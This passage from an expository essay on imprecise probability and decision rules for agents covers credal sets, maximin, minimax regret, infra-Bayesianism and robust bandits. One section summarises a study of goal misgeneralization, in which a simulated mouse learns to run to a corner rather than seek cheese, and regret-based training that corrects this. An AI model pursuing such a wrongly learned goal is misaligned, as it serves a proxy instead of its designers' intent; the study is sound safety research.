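Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, rational modesty requires imprecision*, replies that the argument works against agents with a single distribution but doesn't neatly extend to agents with a set. For example, an agent can be modest if its set contains two distributions that disagree about whether the number is rational. One models the digits as fair coin flips and so assigns probability 1 to the number being irrational. The other spreads its probability over all the rational numbers and so assigns probability 1 to the number being rational. Each assigns probability 0 to the other's answer,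 so the agent as a whole has no confidence that its beliefs will settle on the truth.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think that Weatherson and others have misread Belot. On their reading, Belot objects that Bayesianism forbids modesty, but he doesn't claim that everyone must be modest. They also point out that the topological sense of "most" is a poor guide to probability. If a coin is fair, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, yet the sequences in which this happens are topologically negligible.

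An agent can also be modest without using a set. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, drops countable additivity, the axiom that lets an agent add up the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the modest beliefs proposed by Elga, and by Nielsen and Stewart, can converge to certainty in something false. Weatherson's answer keeps the axiom. The two-member set has a worse defect, though, because no amount of data will make its members agree.

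### Sets that learn nothing

An agent with a large credal set can fail to learn even about an ordinary coin. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the coin's bias, so its credal set contains every distribution over the possible biases. Vallinder observes in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that after 500 heads and 500 tails, the agent's probability for heads on the next flip still ranges from 0 to 1.

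Some members of the set are equivalent to adding α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails to the real flips. After h heads in n real flips, such a member's forecast for heads is (α + h) / (α + β + n). Laplace's rule is the case with one imaginary flip of each kind.

| Imaginary heads | Imaginary tails | Forecast at the start | Forecast after 500 heads and 500 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
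| 99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| 99,000 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.985 |
| 9,900,000 | 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.990 |

As the coin is flipped, every probability function in the set with a lopsided forecast moves towards one half, but the set always contains another that responds more slowly to the evidence and has hardly moved. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Joyce accepts it, arguing that someone who knows nothing about a coin also knows nothing about what the flips reveal.

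Vallinder proves that restricting the starting set, for instance to members whose first forecast lies between 0.1 and 0.9, does not fix the problem. However many flips the agent sees, the members' forecasts still cover the whole original range. Vallinder then suggests limiting the ratio of α to β, but that ratio determines the first forecast, so the theorem rules out this repair too.

An agent can start with a completely open range of forecasts and still learn quickly if the number of imaginary flips is limited. If α and β always add up to 2, for example, the forecasts can start anywhere between 0 and 1, but after the thousand flips they all lie between 0.499 and 0.501. This fits the claim in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) that inertia is no problem for a large class of credal sets. A higher limit, however, makes learning much slower. With 2,000 imaginary flips instead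 of 2, the range after the same thousand flips is 0.17 to 0.83.

The agent could instead discard members that predicted the data badly, such as those that gave an observation a probability below 10%. The order of the evidence then matters. Suppose a member gives 5% to an alarm, 20% to a rattle and 4% to both. If the agent hears the alarm first, it discards this member. If it hears the rattle first, it keeps the member, which now gives the alarm a probability of 4/20, or 20%, so the agent still keeps it after hearing the alarm. A fixed cut-off can also empty the set. No member that treats the flips as independent gives the exact sequence of a thousand flips a probability above 2^(−1000), so an agent that learns the whole sequence at once will discard every such member.

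Vallinder objects that both repairs go beyond the evidence, which is the same objection that advocates of credal sets raised against exact probabilities. If a rational agent must include every distribution compatible with its evidence, and almost every distribution is compatible with having no evidence, then inertia affects far more than coins. The robot could cross a bridge safely a million times, and its probability that the bridge will hold tomorrow would still range from 0 to 1, because only evidence that logically settled the matter could narrow the range.

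This is a convincing argument against requiring the widest possible set, but not against letting an agent choose a narrower one. The agent then uses prior judgment, as a Bayesian does, to decide how fast to learn, but it can still leave open the questions its judgment doesn't settle. For example, the robot might limit itself to a few imaginary crossings, so that real ones soon count for more, without having to say whether the imaginary ones succeeded.

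## How should an agent choose when it has no single probability?

An agent with one probability distribution can choose the act with the highest expected utility. If the agent has a credal set (a set of distributions) instead, an act can have a different expected utility under each distribution, and which act is best may depend on the distribution used. The agent needs another rule for choosing, and the available rules often lead to different choices.

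### Three offers on one urn

Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of drawing a black ball from an urn is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. It can accept one of three offers. A pays 100 if the ball is black, B pays 100 if it isn't, and C pays 35 for certain. If the chance of black is p, A has an expected value of 100p and B has 100(1 − p).

| Offer | Value if p = 0.2 | Value if p = 0.7 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
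|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70 | 20 | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 30 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| C | 35 | 35 | 35 | 80 − 35 = 45 |

Maximin expected utility picks the offer with the highest lower expectation, which is C. An offer's regret at a given p is the gap between it and the best offer available at that p. Minimax regret picks the offer whose largest regret is smallest, which is B. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Savage suggested minimax regret in a 1951 review that criticized Abraham Wald's worst-case rule as too pessimistic. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. They agree, for instance, if the best achievable result is the same in every state.

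Other rules only narrow the options. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended, permits an act if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. A is best when p is above 0.5, and B is best when p is below 0.5. C is never best, because either A or B is always worth at least 50, so the rule permits only A and B.

Maximality forbids an act only if some single alternative is better under every distribution. C is better than A when p is below 0.35 and better than B when p is above 0.65, so neither A nor B rules out C. A and B don't rule each other out either, so maximality permits all three offers.

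Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* lists a still more lenient rule, interval dominance, which forbids an act only if its highest expected value is below another act's lowest. This rule would even permit choosing an offer of 99 on black over A, though A is better at every p.

### Does maximality permit too much?

Critics of maximality object that it gives no guidance where guidance is most needed. In DiGiovanni's question about pausing AI development, suppose the probability that a pause does more good than harm lies between 0.45 and 0.65, with equal stakes on both sides. Supporting a pause is best at 0.65, and opposing it is best at 0.45. Doing nothing is better than supporting a pause when the probability is below 0.5, and better than opposing one when it is above 0.5. Maximality therefore permits all three options, as it would if the range ran from 0.01 to 0.99, so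 most of what the agent has learned makes no difference to its decision.

Part of this objection also applies to other rules. In the urn example, maximin and minimax regret also use only the two ends of the range, but E-admissibility can depend on the probabilities between them. If C paid 55, it would be best only for p between 0.45 and 0.55, and E-admissibility would permit it for that reason.

The lack of guidance is a more serious problem. A person may be content to learn that several choices are reasonable, but a robot at a footbridge has to pick one. If its probability that the bridge is weak ranges from 2% to 6%, maximality permits both crossing and taking the detour, so the robot's behaviour depends on the tie-breaking rule its designers add.

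### The axioms behind the worst case

In *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the maximin rule a foundation similar to Savage's for expected utility. They assume that the agent ranks all acts transitively and is not indifferent between all of them. The ranking is also continuous, so a tiny change in an act doesn't make it jump in the order, and monotonic, so an act with a better outcome in every state is never ranked lower.

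The other two axioms concern mixtures, in which a chance device such as a coin determines which of two acts the agent gets. Under the usual independence axiom, an agent that prefers B to A must also prefer B mixed with any third act to A mixed with that act in the same proportion. Gilboa and Schmeidler require only certainty-independence, which applies this rule just to third acts that have the same outcome in every state. They also require uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

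The urn shows why they weakened independence. By their lower expectations, B is worth 30 and A is worth 20. If a fair coin decides between each offer and the sure 35, B is still ahead, by 32.5 to 27.5. But if the coin decides between A and B, the result is worth 50 at every p, because whatever one offer loses as p changes, the other gains. Mixing B with itself leaves it worth 30, so mixing both offers with B reverses their order.

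An agent whose preferences satisfy all these axioms acts as if it had a convex set of priors and ranked acts by their lowest expected utility across that set. The preferences determine the set uniquely. This gives the worst-case rule a respectable foundation, but it doesn't specify which set the agent should have. In the example, an agent using maximin chooses C only because it has no coin to toss. If it could toss one, it would choose randomly between A and B and expect 50.

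### Softer forms of caution

Maximin gives full weight to the worst distribution in the set, however far-fetched it is. In 2005 the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a more gradual rule, the smooth ambiguity model. It gives an act f the value

V(f) = Σ μ(p) φ(E_p[u(f)])

Here E_p[u(f)] is the act's expected utility under the distribution p, and μ(p) is the weight the agent gives that distribution. The function φ represents how much the agent dislikes not knowing which distribution is right, and keeps that dislike separate from the agent's beliefs.

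Suppose the agent gives equal weight to p = 0.2 and p = 0.7. If φ is a straight line, the agent averages the two values, and B is worth 55. If φ(x) = √x, B is as good as a sure 52. With the much more cautious φ(x) = −1/x⁵, B is only as good as a sure 34.4, so the agent takes the sure 35, as it would under maximin. But the model needs the weights μ, which can be just as arbitrary as a single probability.

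The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent started from a different problem. A central bank has one model of the economy, P, which it knows to be only approximately right. In a common form of their robust control, the value of an act a is

V(a) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(a)] + θ D(Q‖P) }

The minimum is taken over alternative distributions Q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth. An imagined adversary may replace P with a worse model, but is penalized for moving away from P. A large θ makes the penalty heavy and represents an agent that trusts its model. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* describes a closely related version, in which Hansen and Sargent set a fixed limit on the divergence and guard against the worst model within it.

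At the footbridge after a silent reading, the robot's model gives "weak" a probability of 2.4%, and crossing has an expected utility of about 7.3. With θ = 100, the value of crossing falls to about 5.3, still above the detour's 4. With θ = 50, it falls to about 1.2, and the robot takes the detour. The method protects the robot against wrong probabilities, but not against possibilities that P rules out. If P gives a flood zero probability, any Q that gives it a positive probability has an infinite penalty, so the adversary can never choose that Q.

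### Choosing by regret

Minimax regret often leads to bolder choices than maximin. Suppose the robot's range for "weak" is 2% to 6%. At 6%, crossing is worth 3.4, which is 0.6 less than the detour, so maximin selects the detour. But the detour could be worth as much as 3.8 less than crossing, so minimax regret selects crossing. With two acts and two states, minimax regret gives the same choice as using the midpoint of the range, here 4%.

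Adding an act can change which of the existing acts the rule selects. Suppose the urn example also includes an offer D, which pays 160 on black and loses 100 otherwise. At p = 0.7, D is worth 82, more than any other offer, so the largest regret of B rises from 40 to 52 and that of C from 45 to 47. The largest regret of D is 128. The agent therefore switches from B to C, even though it rejects D. This is awkward in a large world, where an agent keeps discovering new things it could do.

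*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* adapts the rule to incomplete lists of states. Each state gets a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and the degrees needn't add up to 1. The agent multiplies its regret in each state by that state's degree. Suppose the robot gives "sound" a degree of 1 and "weak" a degree of 0.05. The largest weighted regret is then 6 for the detour and 0.05 × 104 = 5.2 for crossing, so the robot crosses.

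We can now add a "none of the above" state with a degree of 0.1, assuming only that the detour would be better than crossing in that state by between 0 and 80 units. Crossing's weighted regret could then be as high as 8, so the robot takes the detour. The robot needs an upper bound on how bad the surprise could be, but not a description of it. The same weighting works badly with maximin, because when every payoff is positive, multiplying by a degree of zero makes an impossible state look like the worst one.

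Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, the economists who proposed this method, had applied minimax regret to missing data in their 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, where they asked whether AI was on course to become better than people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data. In one US poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. If the aim is to minimize the largest possible squared error, the best prediction is the midpoint, about 50%. If we assume that support among nonrespondents was within five percentage points of support among respondents, the range shrinks to about 49.5% to 59.3%.

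Polling more people with the same response rate wouldn't narrow either range much. That would take a different kind of data or a credible assumption. Dominitz and Manski saw no sign that AI based on current machine learning would be better than people at finding such assumptions. They are right that computing power cannot replace missing information, but people face the same limit, so the argument gives little reason to expect AI to be worse at judging assumptions.

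Minimax regret can also be hard to compute. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) reports that exact solutions are known in very few cases and proposes a numerical method for the rest.

AI researchers have also used minimax regret as a training target. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn the wrong goal because it usually leads to the same behaviour as the right one. In one test, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the possible average reward. But its regret in those unusual mazes can be almost all of the available reward, so an adversary that searches for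 high-regret mazes will keep presenting them until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ideal regret-based training prevents the failure for any mixture of the mazes the adversary can choose from. In the cheese experiment, standard training failed until about 10% of the mazes were unusual, whereas all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. In a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than standard training because its estimate of the best achievable score was wrong. Worst-case training gives the mouse no incentive to learn if some mazes can't be solved, because every policy then scores zero in the worst case.

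### Elga's two bets

Sequences of decisions test all these rules. Elga imagines someone offering two bets, one after the other, on a claim H, such as rain tomorrow. The first loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent cares only about money, knows in advance that both bets will be offered, and learns nothing between them. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5.

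An agent with a single probability will always accept at least one of the bets, because the first is worth taking if that probability is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4. If the agent's probabilities instead range from 0.1 to 0.8, the first bet taken alone has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10. E-admissibility and maximality permit the agent to refuse each bet, so it can end up with nothing. Elga finds this plainly irrational and concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have exact probabilities.

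The agent could treat the midpoint of its range, 0.45, as its probability, and accept both bets. Elga replies that if the evidence doesn't justify an exact probability, it doesn't justify exact betting odds either. The agent could instead narrow its range to fit its past choices, so that refusing the first bet commits it to a probability of at least 0.6. But then its choices would change its beliefs without any new evidence, as if putting on a raincoat should make you more confident of rain.

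A more promising reply is that the agent should choose the whole sequence at the start. Refusing both bets pays nothing and accepting both pays $5, so every rule described here, even interval dominance, forbids refusing both. Elga objects that an agent that has refused the first bet must then accept the second, although an agent offered only the second could refuse it, and the money at stake is the same in both cases.

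This is a fair objection to a person who decides afresh each time. It is weaker against a robot, because its designers can program it to choose a policy and keep to it. But the robot must then "look before it leaps", in Savage's terms, which works only if it can foresee the later offers.

An agent can also predict its own later choice. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) works this out for maximin. If the agent has accepted the first bet, accepting the second guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves a lower expectation of −$5, so it will accept. If it has refused the first, the second has a lower expectation of −$7.50, so it will refuse. When the first offer arrives, the agent is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, and it accepts both bets without needing to commit to a plan. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) concedes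 that maximin escapes the original argument.

This reply doesn't work under E-admissibility or maximality, because neither rule determines the second choice. Mahtani also argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet in unstable ways, so they can't rely on predictions of their own choices. But a program with a stored credal set and a fixed rule can compute what it will do.

Others defend the lenient rules. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept rules that permit an agent to refuse both bets but don't require it. Chandler adds that Elga offers an intuition rather than an argument for requiring more, though the most lenient rules violate even a slightly weaker requirement. Anyone who uses those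 rules has to accept that a reasonable agent may pass up a sure $5.

### Paying to avoid free information

Maximin passes Elga's test, but it has trouble with new information. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A $1 bet that a drawn ball is "not red" has a minimum expected payoff of 67 cents, and the same bet on "not blue" has a minimum of 33 cents, so a maximin agent chooses "not red". Someone then draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win and the agent is indifferent between them. If it isn't, the minimum falls to zero for "not red" but stays at 33 cents for "not blue", so the agent now prefers "not blue".

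If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, "not red" wins only on blue, whose probability now runs from 0 to 2/3, and "not blue" wins only on red, whose probability runs from 1/3 to 1. The lower expectation is now zero for "not red" and 33 cents for "not blue", so the agent wants to switch to "not blue" and would pay up to 33 cents to switch. This reversal of its plan violates the sure-thing principle, because yellow was the only other case and the two bets pay the same there.

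If the agent foresees the switch, it knows that hearing the news will in effect leave it with "not blue", which it values at 33 cents instead of 67. It would therefore pay up to 33 cents not to hear the news. Elga credits Teddy Seidenfeld with first showing that maximin can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

Dilation, in which evidence widens a range of probabilities, can make an agent reverse its plan whatever it learns. In White's puzzle of the painted coin, the agent's probability for heads spreads from 1/2 to a range of 0.01 to 0.99, whichever inscription it sees. Before looking, it would choose a bet that pays 100 on heads over a sure 40, because it values the bet at 50. After seeing either inscription, it values the bet at 1, its lowest expected value, and takes the 40. By its own rule, it should pay up to 10, the difference between 50 and 40, to avoid seeing the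 inscription.

A robot that reasoned this way might leave a free sensor switched off. If it commits beforehand to keep its "not red" bet whatever it learns, the news can't harm it. But it then has to act against the preferences it has at that point, and it needs a plan for every piece of news it might receive.

### A betting contest

These puzzles show that the rules can go wrong, but not how much the rules worsen decisions in ordinary use. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024), in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, measured this by having programs bet on simulated coin tosses. The programs knew that the chance of heads was fixed but not what it was. The three researchers describe the design in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*.

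In each game, a player saw four new tosses and could then bet on another. The computer drew a random number δ between 0 and 1 to set the stakes. A bet on heads won 1 − δ or lost δ, a bet on tails won δ or lost 1 − δ, and abstaining paid nothing. Each test consisted of 1,000 games, and the coins landed heads 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. All players saw the same tosses and stakes. One player, "Stan", was a standard Bayesian that treated all biases as equally likely at the start and maximized expected winnings. The others started with sets of priors and used nine different approaches to learning and choosing.

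Stan earned significantly more on average than the other players. It was consistently ahead with strongly biased coins, and with the other coins some players matched it but none did better. It was also better at avoiding net losses, even though caution is a common argument for using sets of probabilities.

A single game shows how this can happen. A bet on heads has an expected value of p − δ, where p is the true chance of heads. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the first four tosses are all heads and δ is 0.6. Stan's forecast is 5/6, so it bets and gains 0.3 on average. Another player has a set of priors, each equivalent to ten imaginary tosses with between one and nine heads. Its forecasts range from 0.36 to 0.93, so under a cautious rule it abstains. Over many games, the players that abstained missed early winnings that would have covered their later losses.

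Radzvilas and colleagues conclude that designers face a dilemma, since a wider set represents ignorance better but leads to worse bets. But the contest suited Stan because the coins had fixed biases and independent tosses, exactly as Stan assumed. This made the learning problem nearly as simple as a small world. The result is good evidence against wide sets in such problems, but it doesn't show who would win with a coin that lands in ever longer runs, where Stan's assumptions would be false.

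## Can an agent learn while guarding against the worst case?

The Bayesian player won the betting contest in a world that matched its assumptions. A Bayesian agent has a harder time when someone in its world can predict its choices, because it can't hold a complete model of a predictor that is modelling it.

### A predictor chooses the question

Suppose each round has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is "yes" with probability 1/2, independently of the other. A predictor asks Bob one of them. He can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob thinks he has an even chance on either question, so he expects to gain 5 cents per bet (0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1) and always bets.

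But the predictor knows the answers and can foresee how Bob would bet on each question. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the predictor asks one that Bob will get wrong. Bob's true expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

Ingrid faces the same predictor with a credal set containing every distribution in which the two answers are fair and independent, however the predictor picks the question. She judges each plan by its lower expectation, the lowest expected value across that set. A plan to bet on both questions has a lower expectation of −0.475, whichever answers she picks. Planning to bet on only one lowers it to −0.50, because the predictor might ask that question only when she would get it wrong. Declining is worth zero, so she declines.

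Modelling the predictor won't stop Bob from losing if his distribution over questions and answers doesn't depend on how he will bet. One of the two answers will always seem to have at least an even chance, so he will always find a bet worth taking. Suppose he usually says "yes" and works out that the predictor looks for questions whose answer is "no". When he hears a question, he now gives "no" a probability of 3/4, so he bets on "no" and expects to win 57.5 cents. The predictor foresees this too, and Bob loses as before.

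He can avoid losing by dropping that assumption and letting the predictor's choice depend on his plan. He then expects to lose if he bets, so he declines. He doesn't need to understand the predictor. If he gives some prior probability to "I win a quarter of my bets, whatever I answer", he will stop betting after a few dozen rounds. The hypothesis is odd, because it treats the answer as if it depended on the bet, but Bayes' rule allows it. The example therefore shows only that one kind of Bayesian loses. Ingrid's advantage is that she didn't have to guess the predictor's method.

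Her caution also depends on how much the predictor can foresee. If she could toss a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee, she could answer at random and be right half the time. That plan is worth 5 cents under every distribution in her set, so she would bet.

### Hypotheses with gaps

Infra-Bayesianism extends Ingrid's reasoning to an agent that learns. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes online as Diffractor) work on AI alignment. They developed the theory in 2020 and gave the first full account of it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The theory starts from the idea that an agent that can't learn its true environment may still learn some property of it, such as "every other bit is a 0".

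An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to every bit, including the ones the agent knows nothing about. Mixing several such hypotheses doesn't help, since an average of distributions is another distribution. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because an agent can compute only fairly simple hypotheses and so gives all its probability to simple worlds.

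An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set containing every distribution that has the stated property. The other bits can follow any pattern, even one that no program could compute. Within each hypothesis, the agent assumes that an imaginary adversary, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, picks the worst distribution. But it still has an ordinary prior over the hypotheses themselves. If hypothesis h has weight w(h), the value of a policy π is

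V(π) = Σ w(h) × min E_P[reward from π]

where the minimum runs over the distributions P in h.

Suppose the delivery robot can use a drawbridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge is down and 0 if it is up, or take a detour worth 4. It gives a weight of 0.6 to the hypothesis that river traffic is light, in which case the probability that the bridge is down is between 0.9 and 1. It gives 0.4 to the hypothesis that traffic is heavy, in which case the probability is between 0.2 and 0.7. Using the lowest probability in each range, the drawbridge is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, so the robot uses it. If the robot had no weights and guarded against the worse hypothesis, the drawbridge would be worth only 2, so it would take the detour. Infra-Bayesian agents can use either treatment, so their designers have to decide which doubts to give probabilities and which to handle by assuming the worst case.

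### Remembering what might have happened

A credal set needs a rule for updating. The obvious rule, conditioning every distribution in the set, made the maximin agent at Ellsberg's urn want to switch its $1 bet from "not red" to "not blue" when it heard that the ball wasn't yellow. Its original plan balanced what it would win on yellow against what it would win on blue, and after conditioning it no longer counted the winnings on yellow.

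Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to keep a record of the discarded half. In place of probability distributions, they use affine measures. An affine measure consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and a constant b, and it gives a payoff f the value

a(f) = λ E_μ[f] + b

An infradistribution is, roughly, a set of affine measures, and the agent values f at the lowest value that any of them gives it. When the agent makes an observation, it updates each affine measure as follows:

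(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g])

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the return from the agent's plan. The first part keeps the probabilities of the histories still possible, without scaling them up. The second part adds what the plan would have earned in the histories now ruled out. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1.

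For the urn, let β be the probability of blue, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so yellow has probability 2/3 − β. Both bets win on yellow, so after the news the constant is 2/3 − β. "Not red" also wins on blue, so its value is β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3 for every β. "Not blue" also wins on red, so its value is 1/3 + (2/3 − β), which can be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore keeps its original bet on "not red" and has no reason to pay to avoid the news. When the set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

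A game described by Diffractor and Vanessa shows a stranger feature of this update. You see a fair coin land and then say "heads" or "tails". One of two payment rules applies, and you have no probability for which one applies. Under the first, you get 1 for naming the side that is showing and 0 otherwise. Under the second, you get 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever you say, but if it shows heads you get 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin shows heads and you consider only what can still happen, either answer could earn you 0, so the worst-case rule is indifferent between them until the carried-forward values break the tie.

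| What you would have said on tails | Value carried forward (first rule, second rule) | Worst case if you now say "heads" | Worst case if you now say "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | 0, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The right answer after heads depends on what you would have said after tails. Kosoy points out in the interview that the update therefore depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

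This consistency makes a robot's beliefs harder to share. One Bayesian robot can send another its probability that a bridge is weak, and the second can use it for different goals. But an infradistribution that has gone through several updates mixes a robot's beliefs with its values and plans. The robot must also work out how well its plan would have done on every branch it didn't take, which again requires it to "look before it leaps".

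### Taking one box

The same theory gives answers to Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about predictors. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected you to take that box alone. People who take only the opaque box leave with a million, but the contents are already fixed, so taking both seems to add $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

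Kosoy's agent doesn't need a hypothesis about how the predictor works. The agent assumes that Murphy can choose any prediction, but that a false one would lead to an infinite reward. Murphy wants the worst result, so Murphy will never choose a false prediction. This fits everything the agent observes, since a reliable predictor never makes mistakes. The agent plans as if the prediction will match its choice, and takes one box. Kosoy later replaced the infinite reward with an empty set of distributions, which represents an event that cannot happen.

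The method fails in some versions of the problem. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if you would leave the small one behind when you see the large one full. If the predictor leaves the large box empty, you never see it full, so you never get the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Kosoy can fix this by adding a small chance that the box is full regardless, but considers the fix "a little hacky".

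*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tested a small version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of $1 and $10. Its agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and two when it was below, which is the best policy. But the agent already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. A Bayesian agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction would have done the same.

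### Bandits with an adversary inside

To find out whether such agents can learn, researchers study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms, as if playing slot machines. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version that later papers call robust bandits. Each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set of possible outcomes. One hypothesis is true, and the agent doesn't know which. In every round:

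- the agent picks an arm
- an adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm
- the agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and collects the reward

The adversary can change its choice every round and take the whole history into account.

Kosoy's example is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and both roads cross a third one. The average total number of trips is fixed but unknown, so the agent can learn it. How the trips divide between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights, so the agent assumes an adversary chooses the split. A cautious setting makes the average wait equal on both roads, because otherwise the adversary could send everyone down the slower one. Standard bandit methods don't fit this problem. Some assume fixed odds for each arm, or light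 setting, and others allow the odds to change but need either a small number of arms or rewards that vary regularly across arms.

Regret here has a special meaning. If V* is the highest reward per round that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis, then the regret after T rounds is

R_T = T × V* − (expected total reward)

Regret here compares the agent with a player who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. This is a weaker standard than the usual one. Suppose one arm always yields a reward of 0.5, and another is guaranteed to yield at least 0.4 but in fact always yields 0.8. An agent that plays the first arm forever has no regret by this measure, although it gives up 0.3 a round.

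Kosoy's algorithm assumes the worst case within each hypothesis but acts on the most favorable hypothesis that still fits the data. It picks the hypothesis whose best arm has the highest guaranteed average reward, and plays that arm. If the hypothesis is true, the agent earns at least the guaranteed amount on average. If the rewards fall short, the agent learns that the hypothesis is false and discards it. For a broad class of hypotheses defined by linear equations, Kosoy proved that regret grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Playing 100 times as many rounds therefore increases total regret only about tenfold, and the average regret per round falls to about a tenth of what it was.

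Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, improved the bound so that it grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters rather than its square. They also extended the theory to tasks that take several steps and then restart. For T episodes of such a task, earlier researchers had a bound that grew as T^(2/3), which Appel and Kosoy reduced to √T. Over a million episodes, ignoring other factors, that lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000. Their estimates come from a kind of prediction market, an idea they take partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and an extra, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the market's prediction of reward is too high.

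They also show that low regret doesn't require the world to be hostile. If several hypotheses are true of the same world, the agent earns at least about as much as the most favourable one guarantees. In the two-arm example, if the true hypothesis "the second arm pays at least 0.7" were added, a low-regret agent would have to earn about 0.7 a round.

These guarantees depend on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. An agent loses one round on a bad pull, but a robot that tests a weak bridge by crossing it can't try again if the bridge collapses. Kosoy acknowledges in the interview that learning theory usually assumes an agent can't do anything irreversible.

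### How much computing does it take?

Neither of these papers shows that an agent can run its algorithm in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) shows that an agent can do so in one case, where the set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome.

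Their learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen so far. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, after adding a bonus to the reward of outcomes far outside the ellipsoid so that unfamiliar threats count for less. It plays the arm with the best score until the average outcome moves clearly outside the ellipsoid, then stretches the ellipsoid to include it. The number of stretches grows only with the logarithm of T. If λ is the strength of the bonus, regret is at most about λ log T + T/λ, and setting λ to √T keeps both terms near √T. The researchers first proved a bound of T^(2/3), using blocks of fixed length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

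Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. This happens if the arms fill a shape with flat faces instead of a ball, if the equations include one more unknown as a factor, or if the outcomes fill a simplex, which is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of results. In each of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. In another example, finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

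The simplex result matters most for the robot, since its possible outcomes (parcel on time, parcel late, robot lost) form a finite list. NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and many practical problems may be easier. But infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents that can't model their whole world, and so far it gives them an efficient method only in a narrow setting.

### The trap experiment

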